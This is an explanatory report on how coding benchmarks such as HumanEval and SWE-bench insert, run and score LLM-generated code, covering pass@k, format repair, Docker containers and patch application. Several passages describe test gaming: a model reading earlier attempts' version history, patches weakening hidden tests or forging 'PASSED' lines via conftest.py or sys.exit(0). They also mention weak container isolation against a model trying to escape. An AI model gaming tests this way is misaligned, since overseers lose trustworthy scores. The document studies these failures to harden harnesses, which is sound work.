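# Testing LLM-Generated Code in Containers: How It Is Inserted, Run and Scored, and How Format Repair Changes the Score

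## From a model's answer to a score

A coding benchmark turns the text a large language model (LLM) writes into the percentage people quote for its coding ability. It is a fixed collection of programming tasks, each with tests, which are short programs that run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected result. The score normally depends on hidden tests, which the model does not see while it works. A program called the test harness places the model's text where the tests can reach it, runs the tests and records a verdict. Most harnesses do this inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and installed software that starts afresh for every task.

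Models surround their code with explanation or leave out a line it needs. Many harnesses correct these problems before running the tests, so two harnesses can give the same text different scores.

### Why benchmarks run the code

An older way of scoring compares generated code with a reference solution and gives a higher score the more similar the two are. The usual measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. But programs that behave the same can have very different text. For example, one Python program might total a list with a loop and another with the built-in `sum`. Nearly identical programs can also behave differently, since changing a single `<` to `<=` can break a program.

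Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made this objection in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* and released HumanEval, the benchmark from which today's method descends. It has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They also computed BLEU for every answer from Codex, their code-writing model, and plotted the scores of correct and incorrect answers separately for four randomly chosen problems. The two distributions overlapped so much that a high BLEU score was poor evidence of a working program. In *Beyond BLEU* (2026), researchers had a model turn compiled machine-level code back into source code, then compiled it again. Programs that scored above 0.9 for resemblance frequently failed the check on their results, and programs below 0.7 often passed it.

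Chen and colleagues also gave a simpler reason, which they thought was perhaps the most convincing. Programmers already judge code this way, since most organisations accept new code only once it passes tests.

Resemblance is still used for one purpose, which is to estimate how far a failed program is from a valid one, as *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) does. A failure alone doesn't show this distance. Running code also has a weakness, because tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) found that HumanEval's tests let many wrong programs through.

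### One small task, six stages

A task from Brahman and Mahoor (2026), in *CodeEval*, a benchmark of 602 Python problems, is short enough to follow from end to end. The model must write a generator (a function that hands out its results one at a time) named `running_sum`, which takes a list of numbers and yields the running total. The reference solution is five lines long:

```python
def running_sum(numbers):
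    total = 0
    for num in numbers:
        total += num
        yield total
```

There are three tests. The list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 must give 1, 3, 6, 10, 15; an empty list must give nothing; and 1, −2, 3, −4, 5 must give 1, −1, 2, −2, 3. Suppose a model produces exactly this function.

The first stage is the raw output, the text exactly as the model produced it. A typical chat model writes a sentence such as "Here is the function", then the code in a code fence (between two lines of three backquotes), then a remark on how the code works. The format depends on the model and the prompt. Codex continued the text it received and would have kept writing after finishing the function, so Chen and colleagues stopped it as soon as it began a new function or class. For chat models, Inspect Evals' *HumanEval*, the UK government's version of the benchmark, puts an instruction before each problem telling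 the model to answer with only the function's code.

The harness next has to extract the code from the text around it. For the `running_sum` answer, it finds the fence and keeps what is inside. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) did roughly this, and also kept the raw response so that the researchers could trace odd results to their source. Extraction is harder from JSON, a common data format in which a program must be inside quotation marks, with each line break written as `\n`. Models sometimes escape the break twice, which turns the five lines of `running_sum` into a single line with stray backslashes that Python cannot parse. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that pass rates fall to near zero if this is not corrected. The harness in that study first tries to read the JSON directly, then searches for the expected keys, then tries automatic repair, and finally treats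 the answer as plain text. It also logs which method produced the code, so that researchers can distinguish bad formatting from bad reasoning.

At the third stage, insertion, the harness combines the extracted code with the code that will test it. HumanEval does this by joining text. In the copy of OpenAI's execution code on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and software, the program consists of the prompt, the model's completion, the tests, and a last line that calls the tests with the function's name. The prompt already contains the function's opening line, so the instructions for OpenAI's *human-eval*, the original harness, call for the completion without the prompt. If the harness pasted in a chat model's whole reply, Python would try to read "Here is the function" as code and stop with a syntax error before any test ran. CodeEval's harness executes the candidate code in its own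 namespace (a private table of names), then gives the tests access to the function that has the name in the task. If the model had used a different name, such as `cumulative_sum`, the tests could not reach the function even if it were correct. In benchmarks built from real software projects, such as SWE-bench, insertion means changing existing files.

Execution needs precautions, since generated programs are often wrong and occasionally harmful. Chen and colleagues ran theirs behind gVisor, software that stands between a container and its host machine, and blocked network traffic. OpenAI disabled the line of its harness that executes the code, so that users have to find the warning beside it before they can run anything. Each run also needs a clean environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that in some internal tests, the company's model Claude gained an unfair advantage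 by looking through the version history left by earlier attempts. Harnesses also set different time limits. CodeEval allows 60 seconds per solution, while *EpiCaR* (2026) allows 3 seconds on another set of beginners' problems, so a slow but correct program can pass under one harness and fail under the other. OpenAI warns that some correct programs may also fail on a machine that runs short of memory.

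The fifth stage is log reading. A finished run leaves error messages, perhaps a line for each test, and an exit code, which is the number a program returns to signal how it ended. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) accepts a solution only if the exit code is 0, and counts compilation errors, crashes and timeouts all as failures. OpenAI's harness records "passed", "timed out" or "failed". CodeEval's harness records more detail, separating syntax errors, undefined names and missing answers. These details take little space to store and are useful later, because "failed" alone doesn't distinguish a wrong algorithm from a correct one with a stray sentence above it.

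In the last stage, the task counts as solved because all three tests pass. The model was involved only in the first stage, and software that other people wrote carried out the rest.

### Pass rate and pass@k

The pass rate is the share of a benchmark's tasks whose verdict is a pass. With one attempt per task, it depends partly on luck, because an LLM's output is somewhat random and the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Chen and colleagues therefore adopted pass@k, a metric from Kulal and colleagues (2019). It is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task passes all the tests, averaged over the tasks.

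To estimate it, the researchers generate n attempts per task, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. Suppose a model makes five attempts at `running_sum` and two of them pass, so that n = 5 and c = 2. For k = 2 there are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs, of which C(3, 2) = 3 consist of two failures. The estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. For k = 1 it is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, the plain share of attempts that passed. For k = 5 it is 1, since no group of five can avoid both successes. If two other tasks came out at 0 and 1 for k = 2, the benchmark's pass@2 would be (0.7 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.57.

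Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut of computing 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64 from the observed 0.4 is biased and gives too low a value on average.

The choice of k has a large effect on the score. The biggest Codex model scored 28.8% at k = 1 and 72.3% at k = 100. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k gives the result of picking the best of k attempts with prior knowledge of the tests, which most users do not have. Anthropic says that in coding, the first try (pass@1) is often what matters.

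The value of k also changes how much formatting affects the score. Suppose a model's code is always correct, but each answer has an independent 50% chance of being in a form that the harness cannot extract. Its pass@1 is 0.5, but its pass@10 is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or above 0.999, so the formatting problem hardly lowers pass@10. If the model used the wrong form every time, both scores would be zero.

### All or nothing, and partial credit

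In all of the above, a task counts as solved only if every test passes. CodeEval instead gives partial credit equal to the share of tests passed, so a solution that passes 7 of 10 scores 0.7. One version of `running_sum` starts its total from the first number in the list and adds the others in turn. It passes the tests on both ordinary lists but crashes on the empty one, so it scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 with partial credit.

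Whether all-or-nothing scoring or partial credit is better depends on what the score is for. Nogueira and colleagues complain that pass@k cannot distinguish a nearly correct program from a hopeless one, and Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. Chen and colleagues declined to use partial credit. They noted that APPS, an earlier benchmark, reported the share of tests passed only because its all-or-nothing scores were so low that they were noisy. Another objection is that passing some tests shows less than passing others. A function that should answer yes or no, but always answers no, passes every test whose correct answer is no. For comparing models, the all-or-nothing rule seems safer, though it discards information.

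Partial credit also does little for badly formatted answers. A stray sentence at the top of a Python file stops the whole file from running, so the answer scores zero either way.

### Two kinds of software with one name

A model working on a larger task rarely answers in one go. It reads files, runs commands, looks at the errors and tries again through an agent scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control loop through which a model works on a task. Many sources call this scaffold a "harness", a term also used for the software that runs a benchmark. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which studied the source code of eleven coding agents, describes the two uses as "Same word, opposite direction of wrapping". The agent scaffold wraps a model to make it act, while the benchmark software wraps an agent to run it against tasks.

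De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, distinguishes agent harnesses, which act during the task, from evaluation harnesses, which act afterwards. Long before LLMs existed, software testers used "test harness" for the scripts that run code under controlled conditions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that many of these terms have no universally accepted definition. In this report, "test harness" means the software that inserts, runs and scores the code, and "agent scaffold" means the software through which the model works.

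Scaffolds and test harnesses handle malformed answers differently, and this affects scores. When an edit does not fit the file, a scaffold can return the error to the model, which then writes a new edit itself. A test harness has only the finished text, so any correction comes from the harness. Studies that change both at once are hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found faults in the benchmark, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. With the faults fixed and a less constraining scaffold, the model scored 95%, but these two scores are not enough to separate the effect of the fixes from that of the scaffold.

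### Strict and repaired scores

Format repair is any automatic change to the raw output, made before the tests run so that the harness can extract, apply or execute it. Whether a change counts as repair depends on the task's stated format. Removing the fence around a block of code is a very mild repair if the prompt calls for code alone, but it is part of following the format if the prompt calls for a fenced block. The strict score is the share of all tasks passed when the harness uses the output as the stated format requires, with no repair. The repaired score is the share of all tasks passed after repair.

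Some format repairs are hard to object to because they correct measurement errors. *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025) reports that Dream 7B scored below its published HumanEval results because it sometimes put its code inside fences, and the scoring script counted those answers as failures. Extracting the function reduced the gap to less than 2%.

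Other cases are less clear. The harness in *EpiCaR* adds the function's opening line if it is missing, so as not to underestimate the model over "minor formatting inconsistencies". By contrast, the documentation for Bench's *Code Evaluation*, another scoring tool, treats a solution as incorrect if it lacks `import math`, the line that makes Python's mathematical functions available. Adding either line is content repair, because the model did not write it. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), on translating code between programming languages, found that processing answers before the tests strongly influences measured accuracy and that its effectiveness varies across models, so the choice of rule can favour one model over another.

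Which of the two scores is more useful depends on what the reader wants to know. The strict score mixes programming skill with the ability to follow a format, which is a flaw for someone who only wants to know whether a model can write `running_sum`. It suits someone who feeds a model's answers straight into other software, where an answer in the wrong form is as useless as a wrong answer. The repaired score has its own problem because repair has no natural stopping point. A harness that strips two lines of backquotes leaves the model's function unchanged, but one that adds `def running_sum(numbers):` has written the first of the function's five lines.

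## Running hidden tests in a container

A harness needs only Python to test `running_sum`. A task from a real software project also needs thousands of existing files, suitable versions of third-party packages and a way to run the project's own tests, all of which should be the same every time someone scores a model. SWE-bench, a benchmark of such tasks, is unusually well documented because its developers have published their method, their code and their reasons for changing both. Documentation and source code show what a harness does, but it usually takes experiments to measure how much each choice affects a score.

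### From a pull request to a task

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. Developers propose code changes in pull requests, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept them. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned merged pull requests into tasks. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's files from before the change. The developer's fix is the reference solution, and the tests that came with it are the hidden tests.

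The SWE-bench researchers collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 widely used Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed at least one test file. A script then split each pull request's changes by file path. Changes to files with a word such as "test" in the path became the test patch (a text file that lists lines to remove and lines to add), and the rest became the reference fix. The researchers left out comments posted after work on the pull request began, because these could reveal the answer.

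Next, for each candidate, they restored the project to its earlier state, installed it, applied the test patch and ran the test files that the patch touched. Then they applied the reference fix and ran the same tests again. If any step failed, they discarded the candidate, which removed about half of them. They also required at least one test to fail without the fix and pass with it, since otherwise the tests would give no evidence of a fix.

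The researchers also dropped a candidate if the log of the run without the fix contained an `ImportError` or an `AttributeError`, which Python raises when code tries to import or use something that does not exist. Such an error suggests that the hidden tests call a function that the developer created and named in the fix. A model usually cannot learn that name from the issue, so even a correct solution would fail. CodeEval's tests would likewise fail a correct `running_sum` function if the model had named it `cumulative_sum`.

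The filters left 2,294 tasks, about one pull request in forty. New features often introduce new names, so the filter on names probably leaves the benchmark with a larger share of repairs to existing behaviour. The tasks are also unevenly spread across projects. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 tasks (37%), while Flask, a smaller framework, supplies 11.

### FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS

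SWE-bench sorts the tests by their results in the two runs. The FAIL_TO_PASS list holds the tests that failed without the reference fix and passed with it, which check whether a solution resolves the issue. The PASS_TO_PASS list holds the tests that passed both times, which check that a solution has not broken anything. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests. A model solves a task only if every test on both lists passes. Tests that failed both times and tests that the reference fix itself broke don't count toward the score.

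One task concerns Sphinx, a documentation generator. According to the issue, Sphinx formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues trained for this kind of work, edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. As a result, a test that builds documentation with the setting off failed.

Partial credit works poorly here because the PASS_TO_PASS lists are long. On a task with 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests and one FAIL_TO_PASS test, a patch that changes nothing would still pass the 51 and score 51/52, or 0.98, under CodeEval's rule.

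If a test on either list is missing from the log, it counts as failed. Otherwise, a bad edit that stops a whole test file from loading could be marked as solving the task, because none of the file's tests would report a failure. But the rule also means that a correct solution fails if the harness doesn't detect a test's line in the log.

SWE-bench's *Harness API*, which reproduces the source code of the current harness, contains finer rules:

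| Result in the log | FAIL_TO_PASS test | PASS_TO_PASS test |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | counts as passed | counts as passed |
| Failed, as its developers had marked it to | counts as passed | counts as passed |
| Skipped | counts as failed | counts as passed |
| Failed, or stopped with an error | counts as failed | counts as failed |
| Missing | counts as failed | counts as failed |

Test software skips a test when, for instance, the machine lacks something the test needs. The harness counts a skipped FAIL_TO_PASS test as a failure. According to a comment in the code, a patch that made every such test skip would otherwise have counted as a full solution, because the harness would have found no failures.

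For a few JavaScript projects, the harness counts missing tests as passed instead of failed. With the code checker ESLint, for example, its log reader extracts only the failed tests, so it cannot distinguish passed tests from missing ones. To avoid giving full marks to tests that never started, the harness also rejects any log that has no results and no sign that the tests ran.

### Why SWE-bench moved to Docker

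Jimenez and colleagues originally ran the tests in environments made with conda, a tool that installs a chosen set of packages in a separate directory. After trying other arrangements, they made one environment for each release version of each project. A separate environment for every task would have been the most reliable but took too much manual work, and a single environment per project did not work for older versions. They built each environment for the most recent task of its version, so earlier tasks in that version ran with packages chosen for a later one.

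Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, argue that one environment per project version is too coarse, because two snapshots of the same project may need different packages. They also describe "version drift", in which an installation recipe that once worked can later fail. If a project does not state which version of a package it needs, the installer fetches the newest, which may not work with old code.

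SWE-bench's developers fixed package versions explicitly in April 2024, but results still differed between platforms and between users' machines. On June 27, 2024, they released a harness that uses Docker containers. According to the announcement, SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024), conda environments had left too much unspecified. In the new harness, 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks (99.78%) consistently passed with the reference fix, as did all 300 tasks of the smaller SWE-bench Lite. On the other five tasks, a model could fail even if it wrote exactly the reference fix. The announcement gives no comparable figure for the conda setup, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

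Docker starts each container from an image, which is a snapshot of a file system with software already installed. SWE-bench builds its images in three layers. A base image holds tools that every task needs. About 60 environment images add the Python packages that groups of tasks share. Each task then has an instance image, which adds the project's code as it stood before the pull request and anything else the task requires.

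When a program in a running container changes a file, Docker copies the file into a thin writable layer and leaves the image underneath unchanged, according to the software company LogicStar. Deleting the container therefore discards whatever a model's code did to the container's own files, and the next attempt starts from the same state. Using a fresh container for each attempt would prevent the problem Anthropic had when Claude read the version history left by earlier attempts.

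SWE-bench needs about 100 GB to keep the base and environment images between runs, and about 2,000 GB to keep the instance images as well. A 16-core machine scores SWE-bench Lite in about 30 minutes with the smaller set of stored images and in under 15 with the larger one. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that without a public store of finished images, every user has to build them from source. It now hosts ready-made ones. This saves time and removes a possible source of differences, since two people who build from the same recipe months apart may not get identical images.

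Zhang and colleagues automated the whole process for their benchmark of 1,319 tasks from 93 projects. An LLM agent prepares a Docker image for each task, and the package installer is limited to versions released before the task's starting point. The team repeats the validation several times and keeps a task only if the results agree, which helps remove tests that pass on one run and fail on the next for reasons unrelated to the code. Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests only once without the fix and once with it, which cannot reveal such instability.

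### Hidden tests before or after the model's change

In SWE-bench's 2023 procedure, the harness restored the project, applied the hidden tests and then applied the model's patch. If the patch failed to apply, the harness tried to repair it and apply it again. The current code seems to reverse the order. In the version that runs on the cloud service Modal, the harness applies the model's patch and then runs an evaluation script. This script appears to add the hidden tests, because the grading code treats a log without the script's start and end markers as a sign that the tests were not applied.

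Applying the hidden tests before the model's patch can cause a false fail, meaning a correct solution marked wrong, because models often write tests of their own. Suppose a model fixes a bug correctly and also adds a test to an existing test file, and the hidden tests change the same part of that file. If the hidden tests are applied first, the lines around the model's addition no longer match what its patch expects. The patch may then fail to apply, which leaves out the correct fix as well as the added test.

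The older order can also cause the opposite error, a false pass. If the harness applies the model's patch after adding the hidden tests, the patch can delete or weaken a test, accidentally or deliberately. A harness that adds its tests last can first restore the test files to their original state, so that its own version of each file runs.

This protects only the files that the hidden tests replace. A model's patch can still edit `conftest.py`, a file in some Python projects that changes how the test software behaves. According to a comment in SWE-bench's grading code, a patch could use this file to print its own "PASSED" lines. Adding the tests last also creates a new risk: if the model has already created a file at a path where the hidden tests need to create one, the two may collide.

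### Time, memory, network access and parallel runs

A model's code may loop forever, so harnesses limit how long the tests can run. SWE-bench stops the test command after a set number of seconds. A run that times out yields no results, even for tests that had already passed, and the task counts as unsolved. EvalScope, another evaluation tool, sets two limits for SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark. By default, each command the model runs while working can take up to 60 seconds, and the final evaluation can take up to 3,600 seconds.

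Memory limits are less consistent. When SWE-bench's own code creates a container on a local machine, it sets no memory limit, so Docker lets the container use as much memory as the machine can spare. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* recommends a machine with at least 16 GB. When the cloud company CoreWeave runs the same benchmark, it gives each task two processors and 4 GiB by default. Two people can therefore report SWE-bench scores from the same tests run under quite different conditions.

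The harness searches the logs of failed tasks for messages about exhausted memory, a browser that would not start or an unreachable network, and labels those tasks as likely infrastructure failures. The label is only advisory. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, these tasks stay in the total, as do those that produced no result because the patch did not apply, the container did not start or the run timed out. Readers of the report therefore have to choose the right denominator. If a model solved 120 of 300 tasks and the harness could grade only 270, its score would be 40% of all tasks but 44% of the graded ones.

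Chen and colleagues blocked network access for HumanEval so that generated programs could not do harm online. On SWE-bench, blocking it while a model works also keeps the model from looking up the real fix, since the tasks come from public projects on GitHub. But some tests need a connection, probably including those for Requests, a library for sending web requests. The call SWE-bench uses to create a container does not disable the network. A harness can reasonably allow a connection while it builds the image and remove it before any of the model's code runs, provided that it first checks that the reference fix still passes the tests offline.

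Containers also isolate code less strictly than many people assume. SWE-bench gives its containers an extra permission, `SYS_ADMIN`, because some tasks use browsers that need it to start. This permission allows many administrative operations, which weakens the barrier between the container and the machine. That may be acceptable for ordinary bug fixes, but it is a poor setup for testing a model that might try to escape.

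Isolation can also fail because of a set-up mistake. Suppose a model is told that a security test is a simulation, but its container is still connected to the internet. The model may break into a real system while attacking what it takes to be a simulated target. To catch this mistake, a script inside the container can try to reach an outside address before the model starts, and cancel the run if the connection succeeds. The same script can check that the hidden tests are absent.

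Because each task has its own container, a harness can run many at once. The containers still share the machine's processors, memory and disk, so running too many may slow a correct solution past the time limit. SWE-bench advises running fewer than 24 tasks at once, or fewer than three quarters of the number of processor cores if that is lower. Inspect Evals' *SWE-bench*, the UK government's version, recommends at most 32 containers because Docker can run out of network addresses.

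SWE-bench saves results under a run name that the user chooses. If the user scores the same task again under the same name, the harness returns the old result, even if the patch has changed. A researcher who repaired patches and rescored them under the same name might wrongly conclude that the repair had no effect.

### How a harness decides that tests passed

A program that ends without an error has not necessarily passed its tests. Suppose that a model answers the `running_sum` task with this:

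```python
import sys

def running_sum(numbers):
    return []

sys.exit(0)
```

The function is wrong because it returns an empty list for every input. If the harness pastes the tests below this code, the last line exits the program with code 0 before any test runs. A harness that checks only for exit code 0 would record a pass. This can happen by accident, since many ordinary scripts end by calling `sys.exit`.

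For *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) built a runner that guards against this. The study used 421 short Python problems, 164 from HumanEval and 257 from MBPP, a similar collection. The runner executes the generated code, then the tests, and only then produces a success signal. Without that signal the program fails, even if it ends normally. Before the generated code starts, the runner also saves its own copy of the function that writes the result, in case the code alters how output works.

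In Fetanat's checks, the runner passed all 421 reference solutions and failed every deliberately bad program, including some that returned nothing, exited cleanly or tried to forge the signal. SWE-bench's validation similarly runs the hidden tests without the reference fix to confirm that at least one of them can fail. Fetanat cautions that the runner's safeguards would not stop code designed to defeat them.

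Pass rates under this runner were 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points higher than under the study's previous scorer, on the same answers. For the base model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, pass@1 rose from 31.8% to 33.7%. Requiring a success signal can't explain the rise, because it can only turn passes into failures. A separate fault in the previous scorer seems to explain most of it. That scorer split each problem's tests into individual checks, but it could not do so for eleven HumanEval problems and scored every answer to them zero. Eleven problems are 2.6% of 421, which matches the largest rise. An older scorer could define HumanEval's test function without calling it, and so record false passes. The success signal prevents this, but Fetanat set the older scores aside, so the study does not show how many false passes the signal removed.

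SWE-bench has to grade from logs because its projects use many different testing programs. Its grading code first rejects any log that records a failed patch, a test error or a timeout. It then requires markers showing where the test output starts and ends, and reads the results between them. Finally, it rejects the run if the test command's exit code signals a problem but the log contains no failures, because the log must be inaccurate. This catches some forged "PASSED" lines, though probably not those from a patch that also forces the exit code to 0.

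### Comparing a function with the original

All of these methods need tests that someone has already written. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes R2E, which instead uses existing code as the standard. R2E takes a function from a GitHub project and has an LLM write a harness for it, using static analysis (information that software extracts from code without running it). The harness runs the original function and a candidate version inside the same project and checks whether they behave alike.

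The original function supplies the expected outputs, so a harness can try far more inputs than a person would write by hand. Jain also used this approach in a system that translated Zopfli, a compression library of about 3,000 lines, from C to Rust. The check compared the two versions on more than a million inputs.

The method assumes that the original function is correct. If the original has a bug, a candidate without that bug fails the comparison whenever a test input triggers it. The choice of inputs matters as much as their number. The version of `running_sum` that starts from the first number in the list crashes only on an empty list, so a million non-empty random lists would not expose the bug. Functions that depend on the time of day or on random numbers are hard to compare because two runs of the original may give different results. The harness has to call both versions in the same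 way, so a candidate that expects its arguments in a different order can fail even if its calculation is correct.

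## Putting generated code into existing project files

A harness can paste a self-contained function such as `running_sum` above its tests, but it has to insert code for an existing project at the right place in the project's files. Benchmarks ask for the change in several forms, from a few missing lines to a set of edits across many files, and the form they require can cause correct code to fail.

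### Filling a gap between given lines

In fill-in-the-blank tasks, the model receives the text before and after a gap and writes what belongs between them. The harness then joins the three pieces. Jimenez and colleagues contrast these tasks with SWE-bench, where the model has to work out where to make the change.

Suppose the gap is the fourth line of `running_sum`, `total += num`. A model that writes only this line solves the task. If it also writes `yield total`, it repeats the line after the gap, and the completed function yields every total twice, giving 1, 1, 3, 3, 6, 6 for the list 1, 2, 3. Python raises no error, so the harness logs an ordinary wrong answer. Harnesses therefore need a rule for where to cut off the output, but a poor rule can also remove correct code.

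Indentation can also cause errors, because Python uses it to group lines into blocks. If the text before the gap already ends with eight spaces and the model starts its line with eight more, the file will not run.

### Replacing a function

A harness can also find a function by name and replace it with the model's version. Some benchmarks ask only for the function's body, meaning everything below the opening line. If the model returns the whole function anyway and the harness indents it under the existing opening line, the file still runs, but the outer `running_sum` only defines another function inside itself and returns nothing, so every test fails.

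*CodeBenchGen* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2024) built a benchmark of this kind from functions on GitHub. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the file around each function until it could run alone, instead of recreating each project's environment. GPT-4 replaced calls to outside services with mock connections, and files on disk with strings of text. A model also wrote the tests, and the researchers kept only the tasks whose reference function passed them, which were 1,931 of 4,079 candidates (47%). All of these tasks run in one shared environment. This avoids most of the work of installing projects, but the generated code then runs in an altered file instead of the original one.

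Soni, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Tester* that formats limited to replacing functions cannot change imports, global constants or class attributes. For example, if a fix needs `import math` at the top of the file, the harness cannot insert it there.

### Replacing 212 human changes with a model's

In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried function replacement on 212 real changes to eight open-source C projects, including FFmpeg. Each change affected one function in one file; 187 fixed bugs and 25 added small features. The median bug fix was four lines long. The researchers gave each model the file from before the change, the developer's description of the change and the function's name. They then put the model's function into the file and ran the project's tests. Each model had one attempt.

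Test suites were available for 157 of the 212 changes. The researchers also inspected the code for all 212 by hand because they had noticed wrong code passing the tests. Two doctoral students judged the code independently and agreed on every case.

| Model | Passed the tests (of 157) | Failed the tests | Could not be compiled or tested | Correct on inspection (of 212) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 124 | 19 | 14 | 69 |
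| Ministral3 | 84 | 33 | 40 | 34 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 77 | 21 | 59 | 48 |

Far more code passed the tests than the inspectors accepted. On FFmpeg, GPT-4o's code passed in all 56 cases that had tests, but the inspectors accepted only 10 of its 75 changes. Developers often fix a bug without adding a test, and the older tests pass even if the model hasn't changed the function. SWE-bench guards against this with FAIL_TO_PASS tests, which fail on the original code.

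GPT-4o's 143 incorrect answers fell into five classes:

| What went wrong | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 76 |
| Code that did not compile because it used undeclared names | 29 |
| Function returned unchanged | 15 |
| Fix made in some of the necessary places but not all | 14 |
| Unrelated code deleted | 9 |

The deletions are partly due to how the code is inserted. When a model has to write out a whole function, any existing code it leaves out is deleted from the project. For example, GPT-4o was supposed to add support for one special character to packcc, a parser generator. Its version of the function left out three existing cases unrelated to the task, and the tests failed.

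Format repair would correct few of these answers. In one, GPT-4o used `deque->head`, a field that did not exist, although it had been given the whole file. A harness could make that code compile only by changing the field name, which is content repair. Even that would not have been enough, because GPT-4o had also changed the position calculation that the fix depended on.

### Overwriting a whole file

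A harness that accepts whole files saves the model's text under the old file's name. It doesn't need line numbers or a search to place the code, and the model can change imports and constants too. But the model has to reproduce even the lines it isn't changing. If its output reaches a length limit halfway through, the second half of the file is lost. A comment such as "rest of the file unchanged" also deletes code, because the harness saves the comment instead of the code it stands for.

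Regenerating whole files also wastes output on unchanged lines. The reference fixes in SWE-bench add or remove 33 lines on average, whereas the files in its projects average nearly 150 lines. When Jimenez and colleagues tried whole-file generation as an alternative to patches, Claude 2 solved fewer tasks.

### How a patch works

A patch contains only the changes and a few unchanged lines around them, called context. For each file, it gives the file's name followed by one or more hunks, each covering one stretch of the file. A hunk begins with a header such as `@@ -9,4 +9,4 @@`. Here, `-9,4` means that the hunk starts at line 9 of the old file and covers 4 lines, and `+9,4` means the same for the new file. Below the header, lines to remove begin with a minus sign, lines to add with a plus sign, and context lines with a space.

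Take a file named `totals.py` with these twelve lines:

```python
def running_sum(numbers):
    total = 0
    for num in numbers:
        total += num
        yield total

def running_cost(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += price
        yield total
```

A user reports that `running_cost` gives 0.30000000000000004 for prices of 0.1 and 0.2, because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. The function should round each total to two decimal places. A model finds the right line and writes this patch:

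```diff
--- a/totals.py
+++ b/totals.py
@@ -9,12 +9,12 @@
     total = 0
     for price in prices:
         total += price
-        yield total
+        yield round(total, 2)
```

The edit is correct and the hunk does start at line 9, but the model gave the hunk's length as 12, which is the length of the whole file. `git apply`, the usual command for applying patches, therefore looks for 12 old lines and 12 new ones. It reaches the end of the text after only 4 of each, reports a corrupt patch and leaves the file unchanged, so no tests run.

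A harness recalculates the header by counting the lines below it. Three context lines and one removed line make 4 old lines, and the same three plus one added line make 4 new ones. The header becomes `@@ -9,4 +9,4 @@`, and `git apply` accepts the patch. This is about as harmless as format repair gets, because the lines already determine the counts and the harness adds nothing that the model left out.

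### How tolerant matching can put an edit in the wrong place

Now suppose the counts are right, but the model has made two other mistakes:

```diff
--- a/totals.py
+++ b/totals.py
@@ -2,4 +2,4 @@
     total = 0
     for price in prices:
         total = total + price
-        yield total
+        yield round(total, 2)
```

The header points to line 2, which is in `running_sum`, and the third context line misquotes the file's `total += price`. The wrong line number alone would be harmless, because `git apply` searches the file for the place where the context fits. Because of the misquoted line, the context fits nowhere, and the command fails.

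An older program, `patch`, accepts looser matches. If it cannot match all the context, it ignores the outermost context line at each end of the hunk, then the outermost two, and so on up to a limit called the fuzz. The default limit of 2 is not enough here, because the misquoted line is next to the change. With a limit of 3 or more, `patch` eventually ignores all the context and looks only for `yield total`, which occurs twice in the file. It starts searching from the position in the header, so it finds line 5 and rounds the totals in `running_sum`.

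The program reports success, and the harness records that the patch applied. But `running_cost` still gives 0.30000000000000004, the hidden test fails, and anyone who reads the log will think the model edited the wrong function. If the header had pointed to line 9, the same search would have found line 12 and the patch would have solved the task. Once the context is gone, where the patch is applied depends on the line number, and Soni and colleagues note that models often struggle to get line numbers right.

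A misplaced edit rarely produces a false pass on SWE-bench, since it would still have to make a failing test pass. Its main effect is to make a formatting failure look like a programming failure.

### The commands SWE-bench uses now

The current SWE-bench harness copies the model's patch into the container and tries four commands in order, stopping at the first that succeeds.

| Command | What it tolerates |
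|---|---|
| `git apply --verbose` | A wrong starting line, provided that all the context matches exactly somewhere in the file |
| `git apply --verbose --3way` | A file that differs from the version the patch was made for, if the patch identifies that version and git has a copy of it |
| `git apply --verbose --reject` | Very little more: it applies the hunks that fit, but still ends with an error if any hunk does not |
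| `patch --batch --forward --fuzz=5 -p1 -i` | A wrong starting line, and up to five mismatched context lines at each end of a hunk |

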